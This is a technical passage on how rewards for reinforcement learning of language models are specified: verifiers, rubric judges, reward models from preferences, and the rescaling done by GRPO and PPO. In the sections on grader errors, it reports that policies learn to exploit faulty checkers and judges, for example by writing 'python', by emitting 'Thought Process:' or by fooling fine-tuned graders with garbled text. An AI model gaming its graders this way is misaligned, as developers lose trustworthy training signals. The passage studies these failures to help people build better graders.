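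Language models can write checkers too, with mixed results. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the correct solution. Model-written checkers did better in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where a model wrote a separate program for each mathematical statement to check proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers judged 177 of the policy's outputs by hand and traced no mistake to a faulty program, though that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1% or so. The task is also unusually favourable because a counterexample has an exact definition, which a proper bug fix often lacks.

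### Judges and rubrics

For tasks without a reference answer, the simplest grader is a model judge that scores each response out of ten. The developer specifies very little, and the judge applies whatever standards it learned in training. A rubric makes the standards explicit by listing criteria, usually with weights, and the judge checks whether the response meets each one.

Weng and colleagues took this furthest in the direction of separation. They wrote down the criteria for every training prompt before training began, using only the prompt, and then kept them fixed for every response. The preparation had two branches:

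- A small model sorted the prompt into a broad task type, and GPT-5 then wrote a weighted rubric for it. The instructions called for criteria that a judge could assess one at a time and that would still distinguish between fairly good responses.
- Another model looked for requirements that code can check exactly, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and turned each into a short program. The researchers allowed only a fixed list of constraint types. They ran every program once as a test, asked for a rewrite up to three times if it failed, and then discarded it.

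During training, each response receives up to three scores between 0 and 1. For the rubric score s_r, the judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the score is their weighted average. The code score s_c is the share of programs that the response passes. The global score s_g is the judge's mark out of ten for the response as a whole, divided by ten, and is meant to capture qualities that separate criteria miss. The reward combines them:

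R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

If a prompt has no exact requirements, s_c drops out and the 2 becomes a 1. The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues reasoned that overall quality varies a lot early in training, and that the specific criteria matter more once most responses are decent.

Under this schedule, the specification is not entirely fixed. The criteria stay the same, but which response earns the higher reward can change during training, because the reward includes a setting tied to the training schedule. Suppose two responses both stay within the word limit, so s_c is 1 for each. Response A scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.6 overall, and response B scores 0.7 on the rubric and 0.8 overall. At the start of training, A earns 0.80 and B earns 0.83. At the end, A earns 0.90 and B earns 0.85.

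The researchers tested the reward on RewardBench 2, a ranking test that measures how often a grader prefers the best of several existing responses. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on different versions of the reward, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget the same. The last column below averages each trained policy's scores on two tests of following instructions and one of writing.

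| Reward | Ranking test | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | – | 40.3 |
| Ready-made reward model (Skywork) | 84.1 | 44.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and global score | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 85.1 | 49.9 |

Each added component helped, and the full reward also improved three other policies by between 4.7 and 8.7 points on a wider set of five tests. The code checks improved the ranking test score only slightly but raised the trained policy's score by 2.1 points. Much of that gain came from IFEval, a benchmark of the kind of length and keyword requirements that the code checks cover, so it is weaker evidence of better writing in general. The ready-made reward model ranked responses better than the rubric alone did but trained a worse policy, so ranking tests may not predict how well a reward will train a policy.

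A model judge can give the same response different scores, even with a fixed rubric. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with exact requirements and scored the same 16 responses to each prompt ten times. Without the code checks, a response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, so an update would encourage the response in one run and discourage it in another. With the checks, this fell to 11.8%, and the share of scorings in which the top-ranked response met every exact requirement rose from 48.0% to 69.5%.

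The quality of the rubrics depends on the model that writes them. When an open-weight model wrote them instead of GPT-5, the ranking score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 for rubrics alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 for the full reward. The researchers did not repeat the training runs with the new rubrics.

### Choosing a grader for each query

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets software agents decide how to grade responses to each query. The system begins with a library containing one general-purpose reward model. For each new query, an agent looks for a suitable grader in the library. If it finds none, other agents either search a public repository for a specialised reward model and write the code to run it, or write a checking program from scratch. A new grader joins the library after passing automatic checks.

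Weng and colleagues give every prompt its own criteria but always compute the reward in the same way, whereas RLAR also varies the kind of grader. A maths problem might get an exact match, a translation might get a standard measure of word overlap, and a conversation might get a reward model. The library can grow during training, so part of the reward specification is created during the run. Auditing it afterwards would require a record of which grader scored which response, and of the code that the agents wrote.

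The main evidence for RLAR is that choosing between graders beat using a single one. On RewardBench 2, the agent's choices were 90.4% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation, RLAR raised its average score from 37.8 to 41.7, while using GPT-5 to judge everything raised it to 39.9. RLAR also used about 80% fewer paid tokens than the GPT-5 judge.

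The training comparisons are harder to interpret than these averages suggest. One baseline used hand-picked graders, which rewarded maths answers for matching the correct number, the same measure used in the test. With this reward, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.5 to 42.4. A suitable grader should not cause such a drop, so something else in the training set-up or the mixture of tasks must have affected the results. With the same baseline, Qwen3-8B rose from 32.0 to 95.3. A jump that large on easy problems probably means the model could already solve them and mainly learned to present its answers in a form the test could parse.

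### What grader errors do to training

Since no grader is perfect, developers need to know how much error training can tolerate. The simplest case is random error. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The gap between them, which would be 1 for a perfect grader, is:

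J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two graders of the same set of maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50. In theory, random errors merely slow learning if J is positive, prevent it if J is zero, and teach the policy to give wrong answers if J is negative.

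Experiments broadly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. The policy's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula does not predict. Most of this research may not transfer well to other models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used one from the Qwen family.

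Real test suites produce a different kind of error, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, isolated the effect by changing only the tests that determined the reward. Both versions trained a small coding model with GRPO on the same 250 problems. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred per problem.

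The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points. Zhang found real bugs in about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, while the rest had failed the larger test set for less serious reasons. Yet the two policies differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors without training the policy to make more of them. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger policy or a longer run might behave differently.

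The worst outcomes come from errors that the policy can trigger at will. Gupta and Joshi cite an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker did not have the fault. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Model judges have such faults without anyone planting them. One judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and after training on it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

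Huang and colleagues found that a more accurate grader can produce a worse policy. They first combined a rule-based checker with a small language model that reconsidered only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 26%. When they fine-tuned the small model for grading, it did better on labelled examples, but the policy learned to fool it and averaged only 55.6. In separate tests, meaningless additions such as garbled text could make graders of this type accept wrong answers. Graders that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool.

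An error rate is a poor predictor of how much the errors will damage training. A checker that rejects one correct answer in seven wastes some training, but a model judge that rarely errs on ordinary responses can still ruin the policy if it has a single weakness the policy can exploit.

### Faults between the grader and the algorithm

The learning algorithm can receive the wrong reward even when a model judge's assessment is sound, because code has to extract the score from the judge's written reply. Ding's sample function for verl converts the last paragraph of the reply to a whole number and returns 0 if the conversion fails for any reason. A final paragraph of "6" works, but "Score: 6", "6/10" and "6.5" all produce 0, as does a reply that reaches its length limit before giving the score.

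Suppose that GRPO samples eight equally good responses and the judge gives each one a 6, but one of the eight replies is unreadable. The algorithm receives seven 6s and a 0. The mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 1.98, which gives these advantages:

- unreadable reply: (0 − 5.25) / 1.98 = −2.65
- each of the others: (6 − 5.25) / 1.98 = +0.38

(With the sample standard deviation, the figures are −2.47 and +0.35.) Without the failure, every advantage would have been zero, which is correct for eight equal responses. Instead, the update strongly discourages one of them because of how the judge formatted its reply. The failure would produce the same advantages if the judge had given all eight a 1 or a 10.

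Now suppose that the judge deducts points on a scale from −10 to 0 and gives every response −6. The default score of 0 for an unreadable reply is now the best in the group, so the response with that reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If anything about a response makes the judge's reply harder to read, the policy will learn to do more of it. The same line of code can therefore punish or reward failure, depending on a scale that someone chose elsewhere.

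If the failures are random, they mostly add noise, but they may well follow a pattern. For example, long responses might lead to long assessments that run out of space, and the default would act as an unintended length penalty.

One remedy is to run the judge again, and another is to leave the response out of the group. Leaving it out gives the right result in the example, but it also lets a policy avoid a low score by confusing the judge. Weng and colleagues discard a checking program that fails its test before training, but if a program repeatedly crashes during training, they count the requirement as failed. This can penalize a good response, but the policy gains nothing by causing a crash.

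Other published samples have similar weaknesses. Prime Intellect's example tells the judge to answer yes or no, then looks for lowercase "yes" anywhere in the reply, so "Yes" counts as a no. OpenEnv's example asks for a score from 0 to 10 and then, according to a comment in the code, clamps it to between 0 and 1. If it does, every whole-number score from 1 to 10 becomes 1, and GRPO receives the same reward for a poor response as for an excellent one. Both are teaching examples that developers would be expected to adapt, but both functions return valid numbers, so the software would not normally report an error.

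The best-known fault of this kind happened at OpenAI. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest ratings while keeping its output close to natural language. The instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The rest of the pipeline worked as intended, so the raters' accurate judgements steered the model towards the worst possible output. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving raters a way to halt a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production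 line.

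## Learning a reward model from preference data

When no rule or test can define a good answer, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between answers. The reward specification then consists mostly of data: the prompts, the candidate answers, the labels, and the instructions the labellers followed.

### From comparisons to a score

A developer starts with a prompt and samples two answers, usually from the policy or a closely related model. A labeller then says which is better. Lambert reports that labellers often mark how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but that developers usually reduce this to a choice between the two answers before training. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

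The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring the first answer depends only on the difference:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%, because the difference is still 1.

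The reward model itself is normally a language model with one small layer added. This layer takes the model's internal representation at the last token of the answer and turns it into a single number. For each labelled pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred)

When the model scores the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

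After that, the reward model needs no more pairs and can score a single response.

### What the comparisons leave open

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore changes no difference and no loss, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The two reward models below fit any set of comparisons equally well, because the second only adds 3 to every answer to prompt B.

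| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, worse answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, better answer | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B, worse answer | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The difference doesn't affect GRPO, because the constant cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. In PPO, the value model can learn the constant as part of its estimate for that prompt. But the difference matters if a developer uses the scores to choose training data. Keeping the best two of these four answers would select both answers to A under the first model and both answers to B under the second. Accepting every answer that scores above 1.5 would keep one answer under the first model and three under the second.

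In practice the constants are not arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts, where people had rated every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, from its answers' scores and selected the top 30% again. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, yet the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not depend on the constant. These two models' raw scores must have held some information about which prompts had better answers, perhaps because the same weights score every prompt.

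That information is too imprecise to support a fixed threshold. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of answers in one half of the dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, and 46% to 60% in a related dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains the underlying limit, which is that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar comparisons. If labellers compare code only with code and poems only with poems, the data give no basis for saying that a program scored higher than a poem.

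Developers who need scores that are comparable across prompts have to collect more than comparisons between answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a small reward model to match each prompt's average rating, it selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by an otherwise identical model without that target, but it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead trains a reward model in which a score of zero marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

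### What a label means

Fitting a reward model also assumes that the labellers' choices depend on a certain quantity, and the learning algorithm then uses the fitted score as that quantity. If the labellers were judging something else, the loss still falls and the software reports no error.

The assumption matters most when people compare stretches of behaviour, as in the early experiments with short video clips. The standard assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider the alternative that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose that every step has a reward of −1, and that an agent takes two steps towards its goal in one clip and two steps away from it in another.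 Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4. Most people would surely prefer the first. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret predicted a set of real human choices better than total reward did.

Both assumptions give the same formula for the chance of preferring a clip, which depends on the difference between two sums. The formula sums rewards under the standard assumption and optimal advantages under the regret assumption. An action's optimal advantage is 0 if it is the best action available and negative otherwise. Training fits whichever quantity produced the labels, so if people judge by regret, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the engineers then use as a reward.

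Using the learned advantages as the reward does no harm if the fit is perfect. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the highest possible return is 0 and only optimal behaviour achieves it. The discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. This reward is a form of potential-based shaping, with the optimal value of each state as the potential. Knox and colleagues call it "highly shaped" because the immediate reward shows which action is right. In their simulations, Q-learning improved faster with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

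An imperfect fit can do harm, because adding a constant to every step does not change comparisons between equally long clips. Suppose the network learns advantages that are all 0.2 too high for the earlier corridor from A through B to the goal G, where the discount factor was 0.9.

| Move | Optimal advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.20 |
| B to A | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| B to G | 0 | 0.20 |

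If the learned values are used as rewards, walking straight to the goal returns 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.38, while pacing between A and B forever returns 1.10, so the optimal policy never reaches G. A robot that took the highest-valued move in each position would still walk straight to G, because the error affects all moves equally. An error of −0.2 would instead favour ending the episode early, which is a problem in tasks that should continue.

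Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated labellers who judged by regret. Across 1,080 runs, they compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they correctly predicted which method would do better from whether the agent could collect a positive total reward by looping and whether the best behaviour would end the episode.

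The differences disappeared when the values were shifted so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0. However, this shift could change the optimal policies if people had in fact judged by summed reward. A safer remedy is to extend clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps, which gives the values a reference point. This padding brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not exactly to 0.

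When a language model answers a single prompt, the answer with more reward also has less regret, because both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode. In a conversation, the two can differ because a reply affects what the user says next. Knox and colleagues observe that developers of systems such as ChatGPT nevertheless optimised each reply as if nothing followed it. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already takes the future into account. Adding up the scores over a whole conversation might instead reward the model for prolonging it or cutting it short.

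*SP3O* (2026) objects that judging by regret requires people to know how the environment works and what could have happened next, and it proposes a model between the two. Another option is to change the labellers' behaviour to fit the algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare clips. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards that measure. When people trained in one game and labelled clips from another, only the training in total reward carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to work out. Rewording the question had less consistent effects.

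### Who labels, and what happens when labels conflict

Human labels are expensive. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, and says many teams new to the method use labels from AI models instead. Yang and colleagues list other options, including an earlier checkpoint of the policy and a vote among several reward models. An earlier checkpoint costs little, but it may well make the same mistakes as the policy.

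In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels while building a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set, then added pairs vetted by different labellers. Pairs vetted by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs vetted by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled raised the score 0.9 points above plain model labelling.

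Much of the human advantage seems to come from the working conditions. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol as well.

These are all benchmark scores, and a higher score does not always lead to a better policy. In *AIR* (2025), a prompted language model scored 84.0 on a standard benchmark and a specialised reward model scored 94.3, yet policies trained on the language model's labels did better by an average of 1.4 points.

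Labellers also disagree, and how developers handle this changes the reward. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one answer, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their votes gives a gap of 0.41 between the two answers' scores. If developers record only the majority's choice, the reward model is trained as if everyone had agreed, and it learns a larger gap.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models by treating a share of labels as coin flips. If that share is a fifth, a true reward gap of 1.0 between two answers shrinks to 0.78 and a gap of 4.0 shrinks to about 2.0, but the answers stay in the same order. Uneven attention is more damaging. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when labellers attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, their choices can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores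 can reproduce a cycle. Training still produces scores, but they may rank two answers in the opposite order from the one labellers would choose on careful reflection.

Liu and colleagues treated most conflict as error. In their large automatic stage, they kept pairs whose existing label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with at least one other automatic check. They then reversed the labels on some of the rejected pairs and trained on them too, which raised the average benchmark score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels is a good use of data if the original labels were mistakes, but on a matter of taste it would turn a minority's preference into extra evidence for the majority's.

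### Whose answers to compare, and when to collect more

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so developers prefer to compare answers from the current policy or closely related ones. But as the policy is trained, its answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a larger initial dataset may not be enough. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, it learns the best approximation for the old policy's answers. This will generally differ from the best approximation for the new policy's answers, however many old comparisons the dataset contains.

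The usual response is to collect new comparisons in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ways of doing this, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from the latest policy, trained a new reward model and then trained a policy on it.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Most of the benefit probably came from the larger dataset, because a mixed sample of constant size did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model's errors. Most methods gained little after the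 third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

When preference data is collected in repeated rounds, the reward model depends on the learning algorithm's results, because each policy determines which answers the labellers see next. The labelling instructions can stay the same from round to round, so they are a more durable statement of what the developers want than any of the trained networks.

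## How the learning algorithm rescales and combines rewards

The learning algorithm changes a score before it affects the policy's weights, whether the score comes from a verifier, a judge or a reward model. The algorithm may clip the score, subtract an average, divide by a measure of spread, share the result among the tokens of a response and add it to other scores. Engineers introduced most of these steps to keep training stable, but several also change which behaviour the training reinforces, so two teams with the same reward function can be training for different objectives.

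### Clipping the reward

DeepMind's Atari agents are an early example. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and a larger 2015 study, Mnih and colleagues wanted one algorithm with the same settings to learn many games, although some games award single points and others thousands. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which kept the updates similar in size across games.

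Reward clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each earns 1. The best policy for the clipped reward therefore maximizes the number of scoring events rather than the total score.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation serves a similar purpose, but it discards the size of the differences within a group. If a judge scores four responses 6, 6, 6 and 7, the best one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10 produce the same advantages.

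The division also changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Plain policy-gradient training maximises the average of p over all prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation, with large groups, makes the algorithm maximise the average of a different quantity:

2 · arcsin(√p)

Raising a prompt's success rate from 50% to 60% increases this quantity by 0.20, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases it by 0.64. A developer who rewards correct answers probably wants the highest average accuracy, which counts both improvements equally.

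Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts gain weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates its size on 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the training signal that went to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowered the share for problems of medium difficulty from 22.8% to 17.5%. The formula gives as much extra weight to problems that the policy already solves almost every time as to very hard ones, where the extra weight may be welcome.

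### Dividing by the length of the response

The original GRPO also averages the update over the tokens of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. For correct answers, the same averaging gives each token a larger boost when the response is short. This biases training towards short correct answers and long wrong ones, whatever the reward function contains.

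DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, gave steadily longer responses as training went on. Many people took this growth as a sign of developing reasoning skills, but Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of it. They also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

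Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation, and it divides by a constant instead of the response length. In their comparison on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and did about as well on the benchmarks.

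*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides further evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in response length. In its experiments, a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when using both correct and incorrect responses than when using correct ones alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's responses keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

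### Clipping the probability ratio

PPO and GRPO also stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, ε. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.012 for a token that started at 0.01 and 0.6 for one that started at 0.5. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so it never applies, because no probability can exceed 1.

Clipping can bias the update even when the reward contains no information. Suppose the grader flips a coin for each response, so that every token's advantage averages zero. The expected update would also be zero without clipping. But once a token's probability has risen past its upper limit, clipping removes the updates from positive advantages, and the remaining updates push the probability back down. Below the lower limit, clipping removes the updates from negative advantages, so the remaining ones push the probability back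 up. The token that started at 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, so clipping can push it up but never down. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) derives this bias and argues that it strengthens whatever the policy was already likely to write.

How often clipping applies depends on engineering decisions that seem unrelated to the objective. If the algorithm makes one update per batch of fresh rollouts, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Many systems train on older rollouts to keep expensive hardware busy, so the ratio can differ from 1. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system that typically accepts rollouts from policies up to 32 versions old. The paper also reports ratios other than 1 when the policy had not changed, because the program that generates text and the program that trains the model round numbers in different orders.

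### Putting the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

A developer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the training loss. The two placements can produce different updates, even though they look equivalent.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses and gives the first a probability of 0.8, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The penalty should push the policy back towards 0.5. The usual estimate of the KL divergence is log(π / π_ref) for the response the policy sampled. The table shows the average strength of the push on the log-odds of the first response for different placements of the penalty.

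| Placement of the penalty | Average push towards the reference |
|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | 0.22 |
| Log ratio in the loss | 0 |
| GRPO's original formula in the loss | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.22 is the true gradient of the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the log ratio always gives the correct gradient on average when it is part of the reward, and an average gradient of zero when it is part of the loss. In the loss, the reference model's probabilities don't affect the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's weights, and the remaining terms average to zero because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. A run that mistakenly put the log ratio in the loss would still log a sensible KL value, but the penalty would add only noise to the gradient.

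GRPO's original version puts a different formula in the loss: π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. On fresh rollouts, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the two models. This penalty is most severe when the policy stops writing things that the reference model often would, whereas the usual one is most severe when the policy writes things that the reference model hardly ever would.

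*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) makes the estimate less noisy by using the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, not only the probability of the token that the policy wrote.

Putting the penalty in the reward causes a different problem in GRPO. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. After normalisation, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty coefficient β one-tenth as large would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. On prompts that the policy has already mastered, the penalty determines the whole update, and β no longer controls the penalty's strength.

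### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want several things, such as accuracy, brevity and a particular format. They usually give each reward a weight, add up the weighted rewards and pass the total to the algorithm. But a reward's influence on the ranking of a group's responses depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group.

For example, suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a style score from a reward model has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 4. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.4 for correctness and 0.8 for style, so style has twice the influence of correctness despite having a quarter of the weight. This balance also changes between prompts and during training. Once every response has the right format, the format reward no longer varies, so it has no influence, however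 large its weight.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken et al., 2026) describes a further problem when rewards pull in opposite directions. Suppose one rollout earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and another earns 0 for accuracy and 0.99 for brevity. Their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what GRPO loses by adding rewards before normalising them. In its simplest case, two rollouts each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, and the first rollout receives 0 for both.

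| Rewards of the second rollout | Totals | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

Meeting both goals should produce a stronger update than meeting one, but GRPO treats the two cases identically. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, applies any weights and adds the results. With the sample standard deviation, as in the paper, this gives advantages of ±0.71 for meeting one goal and ±1.41 for meeting both. GDPO then normalises across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

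*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for image captions. It proves that when GRPO adds the rewards first, GRPO treats any two combinations of rewards with the same total the same way, given the same competing rollouts.

Normalising each reward separately also has drawbacks. If two responses get fluency scores of 0.80 and 0.81, they receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the first had failed a safety test and the second had passed. GDPO also recovers less of the training signal than its paper suggests. In one of the paper's examples, three rollouts get a first reward of 1, 1 and 0 and a second reward of 0, 0 and 1. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, although the paper says that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages.

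In experiments that included tool-use and maths tasks, GDPO generally did better than GRPO. The tool-use task rewarded correct calls to external software and the right output format. The maths task rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
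| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but neither method made the original models more accurate. Training did make their answers much shorter. On easier problems the methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. In a separate project on questions about images, Chen and colleagues found that GDPO improved accuracy by about 2% on average.

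Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried summing the rewards as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. On the tool-use task, accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the responses had the correct format. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The difference in scale between the two rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO added the same rewards and learned the format. A correction that works for a single reward may therefore fail when two rewards are combined.

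### Weights, gates and constraints

Even with GDPO, reward weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. In the maths experiments, both algorithms reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, so the policy earned the length reward almost regardless of its weight.

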